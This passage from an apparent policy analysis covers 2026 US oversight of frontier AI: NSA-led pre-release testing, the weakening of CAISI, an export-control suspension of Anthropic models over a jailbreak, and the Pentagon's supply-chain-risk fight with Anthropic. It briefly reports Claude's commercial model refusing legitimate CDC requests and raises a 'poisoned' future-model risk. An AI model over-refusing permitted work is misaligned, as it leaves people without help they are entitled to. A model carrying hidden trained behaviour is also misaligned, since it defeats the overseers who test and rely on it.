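Neither the developer nor the Commerce Department has a formal way to appeal. A company that thinks the NSA has misjudged its model has no designated official to complain to, and the order creates no rights enforceable in court. The Secretary of Commerce can ask to see the President, as any Cabinet member can. By contrast, in 1946 Congress gave the military Secretaries a formal right to take disputes to the President, and in 1989 NIST had a written procedure for taking its disputes with the NSA to the President.

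A developer that can refuse to take part may not need an appeal. Refusing is in some ways better than appealing, because the developer does not have to persuade anyone. Whether a developer can really refuse depends on what the government does to companies that displease it.

The order also has no rule for a review that runs late. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) calls it "anybody's guess" what would happen if the testers had not finished after 30 days, or had finished but disagreed with the developer about how to fix a problem. The developer could apparently release the model anyway, but might fear legal or financial retaliation.

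There are also no published criteria for choosing trusted partners, even though early access to a powerful model is valuable. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, gives the extreme example of an administration secretly approving only one political party as a partner before an election. The Center has no evidence that anyone has planned this, but nothing in the order would prevent it.

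The Congressional Research Service noted more practical problems. The White House provided no new money and did not make clear which organisations would do the technical work. Storing sensitive details about many companies' models on government computers would also attract hackers. Because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, a model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone designing a biological weapon would not count as covered.

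### How the Commerce Department lost the lead

President Biden had given civilians the main role in testing frontier models. His administration created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023. In October 2024 he signed National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which made the institute the government's main point of contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing. It also required the NSA to develop classified tests of models' offensive cyber capabilities in coordination with the institute.

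The Trump administration kept most of this arrangement for more than a year. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained the industry's main contact in the government, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. Its new mandate was to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that might threaten national security and to work closely with the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, according to the Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*.

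CAISI already had access agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers gave it versions with weaker safeguards so that its staff could test capabilities that the usual safeguards might hide. The new agreements also allowed testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*.

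The same month, Trump decided not to sign an early draft of the executive order because he feared it would slow innovation. The draft gave the government 90 days with each model. According to the Brennan Center, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had recently stepped down as the President's AI adviser, reportedly helped persuade him not to sign, and dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days. The final version also added the clause about mandatory licensing, according to Just Security. A critic quoted in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a LessWrong post, said the two texts were otherwise almost the same.

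Public debate was mostly about how long the government could delay a release, but officials also disagreed privately about who should do the testing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which relies on unnamed sources, describes the order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, who had both wanted security to count for more in evaluations. Other officials complained that the order told a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. OpenAI lobbied for CAISI to keep its powers.

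### CAISI under pressure

CAISI was in a poor position to defend itself. Its budget is $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, said it had far fewer technical staff and much less computing power than the companies whose models it tests (quoted in Gold, *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models*, 2026).

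The centre also kept losing its leaders. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took charge. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that people attributed his removal partly to the administration's dislike of his former employer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has run the centre as acting director.

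In June, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the executive order. The agencies reported in August that the framework was finished, but the Associated Press found in November that the centre was still not publishing. Its staff continued to test models, but the public and most outside researchers lost the only regular account of the government's findings.

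The White House has since become more directly involved with the centre. In October The Information reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, a White House official attributed the move to problems coordinating with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the President's preferred term for AI.

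Critics fear that political staff will soften or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others told the Associated Press that being closer to the President might bring the centre more influence and money. Both could happen. White House staff are not part of the armed forces, so the move does not put CAISSI under military control. It might let the centre give the President a second opinion on the NSA's results, but its staff, who have seen two directors leave within a year, would have to feel free to disagree with the NSA.

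### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the government used a much stronger power than any the order contained. Anthropic had just released its Fable 5 model to the public. It offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, only to selected users such as cybersecurity specialists.

On the evening of Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. The company switched off both models for everyone rather than try to sort its customers by nationality, as National Law Review explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The directive was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

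A US official confirmed to Bloomberg that the directive came from the Commerce Department (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026). Officials were apparently worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. Anthropic said that officials had described the problem only verbally, and that the technique exposed a few minor flaws which other public models could find without a jailbreak. The company argued that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments for all frontier model providers" (quoted in Verdict's *Anthropic suspends Fable 5, Mythos 5 access for foreign nationals*).

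This is Anthropic's account, and the company had an obvious interest in making the problem sound small. But the department published nothing that would let outsiders check the account. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department had lifted the controls by 1 July, still without explaining them.

CAISI seems to have tested one of the models a few days before the shutdown, but Transformer reports that the results had little influence on the decision, which it attributes to a struggle among people with access to the President, including Sacks, Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff. The NSA's benchmark could not have determined the decision because the agencies had not finished it.

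The Commerce Department, a civilian department with its own testing centre, took the most drastic step against a frontier model so far. Civilian control did not protect the developer from a sudden and secretive decision. The executive order gives the NSA the leading role in testing but no power to block a company's actions. Commerce has only a minor role in the order, but it can legally stop a company from serving foreigners.

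OpenAI was more cautious two weeks later, on 26 June, when it gave its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. The government approved a broad release on 8 July, according to a report that the Center for American Progress cites.

The Center for American Progress concludes that the United States now has a de facto licensing system, because companies have seen what may happen if they refuse. It probably overstates how much it can know about OpenAI's reasons, since a company might agree to a short delay just to stay on good terms with a large customer. It concedes that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. But it is right that government requests have put more pressure on companies since June.

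Anthropic and its think-tank defenders want roughly the same remedy. The company said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026)). The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the President a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review.

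### What is known of the framework in practice

The voluntary framework was due on 1 August. A White House official said that the agencies had met the deadline and were discussing what to do next (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The White House did not publish the framework. Members of Congress called the administration's approach "ad-hoc" (Tucker, 2026, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*), and several senators wrote to ask for details. The framework was still secret in mid-October, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could not establish which models it covered or who was allowed to read it.

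The framework leaves out models whose developers publish the weights. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said that it "was never going to be the right tool" for the leading Chinese open models. He has a point, because a Chinese company is very unlikely to volunteer its models to the NSA. But American companies publish weights too, and testing those models before release would be especially useful because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

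Officials have not said which companies take part. In August, Tim Kosiba said the NSA wanted access to every model. According to ExecutiveGov, he said that talks with developers were under way but did not say whether any had shared an unreleased model or whether the scheme was fully running. The NSA would find it hard to get access to "all the models" through the framework alone, since the order covers only those above the threshold.

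Clearer evidence of cooperation came in December, when the NSA, CISA and Cairncross's office announced that American developers had told them about discoveries that weakened some of the cryptography now in use. After assessing the discoveries with the companies, the agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat but urged everyone to upgrade their encryption faster, according to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google backed the call in a joint statement, the Associated Press reported in *Tech Companies Back U.S. Call to Upgrade Encryption Systems* (2026).

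The companies evidently trust the NSA enough to bring it sensitive findings. But nobody has said whether the discoveries came from the 30-day reviews, and the agencies did not name the affected ciphers. NIST, which sets the government's civilian encryption standards, was not among the three bodies that issued the warning.

### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a new group to coordinate the government's work on AI. He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. The leadership therefore includes a defence official but no one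 from the Commerce Department.

The group has no announced power to approve models or settle disputes between agencies. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* describes it as a coordinator rather than a regulator. The group will talk to AI companies, consumers, religious organisations and operators of critical infrastructure. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), it will also review how agencies learn about AI-related hacks, jailbreaks and other failures, and recommend better responses, including under existing government powers. Those responses could include the export controls that the Commerce Department used in June.

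Clayton's group must report within 120 days, by around 1 February 2027, on the technology's risks and opportunities and what role the government should have in overseeing it. In November the White House told the Associated Press that the President had formally established the group and had also asked his council of science and technology advisers for a report on risks.

Since the group reports directly to Trump and Wiles, it might become an informal way to appeal decisions. Pentagon officials who disliked a decision could raise it through Michael, while Lutnick would have to go through colleagues from other departments or approach the President himself. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center, told the Associated Press that the choice of Clayton and Michael treats model safety as a matter for secrecy and executive discretion, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.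 Ferguson's presence partly addresses this concern, because his agency is responsible for consumer protection.

### Whether the NSA should lead

The case for NSA testing rests on the agency's knowledge of what skilled attackers can already do, which a tester needs in order to judge whether a model makes attacks more dangerous. The NSA watches foreign hackers and employs its own, so it can compare a model's work with secret techniques that a civilian tester may never have heard of. It can also run the tests on secure networks. If the benchmark is classified rather than public, developers cannot train a model to pass tests they have never seen, and foreign governments do not learn which skills worry American officials.

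The civilian alternatives are currently weak. According to the Brennan Center, CISA has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials. The NSA mostly escaped these cuts, although the administration purged its leadership in 2025.

These are good reasons for the NSA to carry out the cyber tests, but weaker reasons for its Director to set the threshold and decide which models meet it. Under NSM-25 the government could use the NSA's knowledge while civilians dealt with the developers, and CAISI's agreements of May 2026 would have let civilians test models in classified settings too. The government has made CAISI weak by giving it little money and removing its director, but could strengthen it for less than the cost of a fighter aircraft.

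Critics most often complain about secrecy. Hickok worries that developers may never learn how their own models scored, and the LessWrong critic argues that employees of AI companies have a right to know how the scheme works. Officials could partly address both complaints by publishing the general results and keeping the test questions secret, much as CAISI did before June.

Liu objects that the same official writes the standard and applies it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. She proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess models before the agencies decide, and that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres have staff with security clearances and take no money from AI developers. But the Department of Defense sponsors most of those she names, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the NSA. Her second proposal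 looks easier and more useful, because a list of qualifications for partners would reveal little.

The NSA's interest in attacking foreign networks is harder to deal with. If its testers use an unreleased model to find an unknown flaw in a popular router, telling the manufacturer would make everyone who owns one safer, but keeping quiet might let the NSA or Cyber Command use the flaw against a foreign target. The same temptation could affect which partners get the model early, since the agency has little reason to want early access for a company whose products it hopes to exploit.

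The government has some protection against this. Under a policy published in 2017, an interagency committee that includes the Commerce Department decides whether to disclose such flaws. Executive Order 14409 creates a clearinghouse, led by the Treasury, to find software flaws and get them repaired. But the White House did not require testers to send the clearinghouse what they find, and outsiders would have no way of knowing if testers held something back. The NSA's support for Dual_EC, a random number generator with a probable trapdoor, is a reason not to rely on the agency's word alone.

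The NSA is also a customer. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the agency lost access to the model in June during a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. An agency that wants every new model has a reason to set the threshold low, because it can ask for early access to each model above it. It might also be lenient with a supplier it depends on. Companies can limit the risk from a low threshold by declining to take part, if they are really free to do so.

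### The British AI Security Institute

Britain has kept civilians in the lead. Its AI Security Institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no power to block a release. According to Transformer, the institute has more than three times the staff of CAISI and almost six times the funding (the Associated Press puts the budget at about eight times as much). Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the Prime Minister. The institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ became the institute's interim director in September 2025. The institute can therefore draw on intelligence expertise without letting the intelligence agencies decide what to test or what to say.

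The British institute also appears to have been more useful to American developers than CAISI, their own government's centre. Transformer found that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credited the institute with finding several vulnerabilities, and CAISI with none. CAISI may have found some that nobody could publish. But the institute depends on foreign companies for its models and on the American government for permission to see them. It had helped to test Fable 5 before the launch, yet the June directive covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world and, on its face, made no exception for British officials. Conner could not tell whether the unpublished framework forbids developers to share covered models with foreign governments. If it does, the institute could lose early access to the models it most needs to test.

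## Pentagon contracts with AI developers and the dispute with Anthropic

Through the NSA's testing scheme, defence officials can see a new model early if its developer agrees. To use a model in its own work, the Department of Defense usually has to buy it under a contract that sets what the department may do with the model, what the two sides must tell each other, and who can change or withdraw it. Congress set such terms for atomic energy by statute in 1946, but the Pentagon and an AI company have to negotiate them. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic failed to agree, and the government went much further than ending its purchases from the company.

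### What four companies signed in July 2025

In July 2025 the Department of Defense signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract records, many heavily redacted, that The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The companies agreed to build prototypes of AI tools to "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making", for purposes ranging from logistics and intelligence to "warfighting". These prototypes became the basis for tools that the department now runs on its classified networks.

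All four agreements contain an "information sharing" provision, under which data passes both ways between the Pentagon and the developer. It loosely resembles a 1946 rule requiring the Atomic Energy Commission and the armed forces to keep each other informed. Congress published that rule, but the public learned of the provision through a lawsuit, more than a year after the agreements were made.

Anthropic's usage policy limited what customers could do with Claude, its general-purpose model. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy for defence users was looser than the commercial one. It allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence, collect some kinds of intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. It always prohibited the mass surveillance of Americans and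 "lethal autonomous warfare", which roughly means letting the model run weapons that kill without a human decision.

These prohibitions were only promises, because Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy. The department did not treat the policy as a security problem. After 18 months of vetting, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the policy was in force.

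### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing a new deployment of Claude on GenAI.mil, a Department of Defense AI platform. The department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of Defense, instructed officials to put "any lawful use" language into all the department's contracts for AI services.

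The Pentagon's main argument was about authority. It said that the law already limits what the armed forces may do, and that their commanders answer to an elected President, while a software company answers to its owners. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave two different reasons for refusing. He said Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably enough, given the consequences of a mistake. The department could have answered this technical claim with tests, or by waiting for a better model. His objection to surveillance was mostly about the law. He argued that AI makes it possible to watch Americans "in ways that existing law was not written to address". Better models would make that problem worse. He also thought Claude might collect more information about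 Americans than its user intended.

The surveillance objection is harder for the Pentagon to answer, because limiting use to what is "lawful" restricts less than it seems to if the law is out of date. The department's own lawyers also initially decide what is lawful, and outsiders rarely see classified work. But Anthropic's terms were vague too. Somebody would have to decide when surveillance becomes mass surveillance, and the Pentagon did not want a supplier to have any part in that decision.

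Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, handled the talks with Amodei. He later told the court that in a meeting on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders had said the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a prohibition. Anthropic was apparently offering flexibility, but to a commander, having to call a company during an operation would look very much like asking for permission.

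Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier. That would have been a normal end to a failed negotiation.

### From the ultimatum to the designation

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and his colleagues. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it working with the department, its affiliates or any other agency. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

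The two threats contradicted each other, as the court later noted, because one implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the other implied that it was essential.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide the access the department requested.

The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted on social media that he was directing every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. Agencies that depended on it, such as the Department of Defense, would have six months to phase it out. Hegseth then posted that he was directing his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with the company.

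Civilian agencies, which had no part in the dispute, began complying within hours. The Treasury and the State Department stopped using Claude. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the civilian agency responsible for American warheads, sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

Michael wrote a four-page memorandum describing the risk only afterwards, on Monday 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal decisions on 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft of a contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On 5 March the department's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

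### Two laws and their limits

Hegseth relied on two statutes, and much of the later confusion comes from treating them as one. Congress passed the older, section 3252, in 2010 because it feared that foreign suppliers might sabotage sensitive military computers. The newer, section 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains how their wording differs.

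| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the department used it to do | Exclude Anthropic from contracts for national security systems | Exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' work for it |
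| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) |
| Result so far | Anthropic won, 27 August 2026 | The department won, 25 September 2026 |

Neither designation goes as far as the two posts of 27 February. Section 3252 does not let the Secretary stop other agencies from buying a company's products or bar defence contractors from doing unrelated business with it. An aircraft manufacturer that used Claude to answer its staff's questions about holiday pay would violate Hegseth's announcement, but would not obviously violate either designation.

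The boundary is still unclear in practice. Under the usual contract clause for section 4713, a contractor may not provide or use an excluded product "as part of the performance of the contract". National Law Review's article raises the question of whether that covers an accounting program that indirectly supports the work, or another supplier's tool with Claude built in. Some contractors may decide that removing Anthropic's products entirely is safer. If enough of them do, much of Hegseth's boycott will take effect even though the government lacks the power to order it.

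### The Pentagon's case for calling Anthropic a risk

Michael argued in his memorandum that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He said the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He wrote that the risk had grown during the talks because Anthropic insisted on limits beyond the law, wanted an approval role in operations and became increasingly hostile in the press. He added that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude in an active operation.

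The lawsuit undermined the fear that Anthropic could shut down its models remotely. Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not access, alter or turn off a model once the department or its contractor had deployed it. A deployed Claude model does not change, so to update it Anthropic has to train a new model and supply it as a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. The department's custody of the deployed models weakened Anthropic's control over them, but the department seems not to have realised, or not to have said, how much this protected it.

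The complaint about the active operation also had little support. It was based on a comment that an unnamed Anthropic executive made to another supplier, and the record does not show whether the executive's concern was ethics, legality or Claude's ability to do the job. Amodei told the department before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

The government's lawyers then relied more on the risk that Anthropic might deliver "poisoned" future versions of Claude. This was a better argument, because a department that wants the best models has to keep accepting new ones, and testers cannot be sure of finding everything a developer has trained into them. But the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other black-box model, so its remaining argument was that officials no longer trusted Anthropic.

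The Pentagon could have made a stronger case by citing a 2025 episode at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the civilian public health agency. The commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the agency's staff. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, and nobody suggested that the company had acted maliciously. But the refusals show that a supplier's training choices can interfere with legitimate government work even when nobody at the company intends it.

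Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's policies, has made the Pentagon's argument more calmly than the Pentagon did. Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to the uncertainty when a supplier whose model is critical to a mission "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". That uncertainty is a good reason to choose a different supplier, but it does not explain why the government should stop a company's other customers from buying from it.

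### What the two courts decided

Anthropic sued in federal court in San Francisco and in the D.C. Circuit on 9 March. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the actions challenged in her court. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the separate designation challenged there while it considered the case. It weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the prospect of judges managing how the department obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation*.

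In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin found that Anthropic was not an adversary under section 3252 and that Hegseth had no authority to order the boycott. The department had also broken its own procedures. The law requires the Secretary to find that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, but nothing in the record showed what alternatives he had considered. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the Under Secretary for Intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract, had written it instead.

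Lin also held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in breach of the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair chance to respond. She cited the posts, Michael's email about being "very close", and the fact that officials had hurriedly written their reasons after Hegseth announced the result. She ruled against Anthropic on one point, holding that it had not shown that the President lacked any power to issue his directive.

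The ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California did not require anyone to buy Claude. The court stated that the department could choose its supplier and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the department. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that stop it from doing certain tasks, and that this counts as manipulating the product under section 4713. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

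The majority also accepted that Hegseth could exclude Claude entirely rather than review its uses one system at a time. It doubted that the label itself had done much harm, noting that Anthropic's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion since the exclusion.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious tampering, so it should cover only similarly subversive or deceptive conduct. On the majority's reading, the government could label any contractor a risk for enforcing a lawful restriction in good faith.

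Her worry seems justified. Developers of frontier models commonly train them to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading a Secretary who dislikes what those models refuse could use the same law against Anthropic's competitors. National Law Review's article gives a more ordinary example, a software company that can cut off customers who do not pay. In the majority's defence, Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, where it had written "an adversary" eight years earlier, and a supplier with good intentions can still cause a military computer system to fail.

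The two rulings on the statutes are compatible because they concern different statutes, but the rulings on free speech are much harder to reconcile. The D.C. Circuit found that the department had excluded Anthropic because of a contract dispute, and had never retaliated during the years when the company campaigned for AI safety. That finding adequately explains why the department stopped buying Claude, but it is a weaker explanation for why Michael listed Anthropic's hostile manner "through the press" among the things that made it a risk, or why the President told civilian agencies to stop using the model too.

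On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, if necessary with all its judges. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). A week later 17 former national security officials, including Avril Haines, a former Director of National Intelligence, filed a supporting brief. They called the designation a "sham process" and warned that companies would avoid adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation, as MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports.

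The government opposed the request for rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). This is hard to reconcile with its claim that the case concerns who controls military AI. Two days later, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, since it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

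At the end of November, the department could therefore keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work its contractors did for it. But Lin's ruling remained in force against the wider boycott, the section 3252 designation and the orders civilian agencies had used to carry out Trump's directive.

### What the other companies accepted

Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced a deal to supply it with AI. OpenAI and the department said they had agreed on a "safety layer". In an internal memo that leaked soon afterwards, Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" and called much of the two parties' messaging "straight up lies". Amodei was not a neutral judge, since OpenAI had just taken Anthropic's place. Outsiders could not check OpenAI's description of the safety layer because they could not read the contract.

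The records The Intercept obtained fill only part of this gap. They include one contract covering OpenAI's deployment on classified networks, but in September the news organisation was still waiting for the equivalent documents from the other companies.

Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reports on P00003, a modification to OpenAI's 2025 agreement. In the modification, the Pentagon asks for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the government both signed a separate document on 6 February 2026, which indicates that the company agreed to an expanded P00003 that day.

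OpenAI denies that it ever accepted this language. Its spokesman said that the text was an early Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the phrase and that the final contract leaves it out. The Pentagon also denies that the clause was agreed. But The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of those released is marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the version with the clause was the signed one. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer said to disregard that answer because the Pentagon needed more time to look into it.

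OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since a government office could easily release the wrong version of a document that went through several drafts. But the department could settle the matter by releasing the signed text. The records at least show that the Pentagon asked for the clause.

The request matters because a company can agree to all lawful uses and still deliver a model whose training leads it to refuse to help with some of them. A clause on refusal rates would prevent this and give the department a say in how the model is trained. The public would also find such a clause much harder to notice than a change in a usage policy, since companies publish their policies, while the department's version of a model runs on networks that outsiders cannot reach.

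Hegseth told Anthropic that no other supplier had ever raised the same concerns. Even if that is true, it does not show how those suppliers' models will behave.

### What NSPM-11 adds

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which covers military and intelligence AI and replaced Biden's 2024 memorandum. Four parts of it affect suppliers directly.

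- Speed: agencies must make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay". Within 120 days they had to review their buying procedures, so that their staff would no longer have worse models than the public.
- Control: agencies must ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.
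- Termination: agency heads must end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the memorandum's policies. This also covers companies that work as subcontractors.
- Waivers: agency heads may set up a process for exceptions of up to a year where they need the relationship for national security. They must report each one to two of the President's assistants within 30 days.

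The control clause is about what a company is able to do, and a company that hosts a model can still switch it off after promising in a contract not to. An agency that read the clause literally would insist on running its own copy, so the clause pushes the government towards custody of the weights. It is less clear whether a model that refuses a request is "preventing use" of itself. An agency arguing that it is could cite the memorandum's requirement that AI systems be "steerable".

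The phrase "any lawful use" comes from Hegseth's January instruction, not the memorandum. The instruction covers only his department, and a later Secretary could withdraw it. The memorandum does address Anthropic's two subjects. It forbids unauthorised or unlawful surveillance, and it gives Hegseth 90 days to update the department's directive on autonomous weapons, which he must then review every year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to civil liberties. The yearly reviews of the weapons directive could also change what "lawful use" covers, so a company that accepts the term today cannot know what the department will allow itself to do with autonomous weapons in two years' time.

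Agency heads have wide discretion under the termination clause. The memorandum does not specify how many incidents make a pattern, and it gives a company no hearing or appeal. Its last section says it creates no rights enforceable in court, though a company could still sue under other laws, as Anthropic did. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) expects agencies to turn the memorandum's policies into contract requirements, so suppliers would at least know what they have to do.

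The waivers look like a response to a practical problem, since the government evidently did not believe that all suppliers were interchangeable. Breaking Defense read the memorandum as an invitation to every AI company but Anthropic, with an exception for Mythos, which the NSA was already using. The government had begun discussing Mythos with Anthropic in April, while telling the courts that the company was a danger.

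### Who settles a disagreement

A dispute between a company and the Pentagon has no neutral arbiter with authority over both sides, because the President runs the Pentagon. In the dispute with Anthropic, Trump announced his decision in February, before the deadline had passed and before any official had written down the grounds for it.

Contracting officers, who negotiate and sign the government's purchases, would normally look for a compromise. Since January they have had little room for one on usage limits, because Hegseth's instruction applies to every AI contract. Michael was the real negotiator in Anthropic's case. He bargained over the terms, assessed the risk the company posed, and then defended that assessment in court. The department ignored an existing rule meant to prevent this.

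Judges are independent of both sides, but their rulings come late and can resolve only part of the dispute. Anthropic waited more than five months for a final ruling in one court and more than six in the other. Courts can strike down a penalty, but they cannot write a usage policy or decide whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon could still decline to give it a defence contract.

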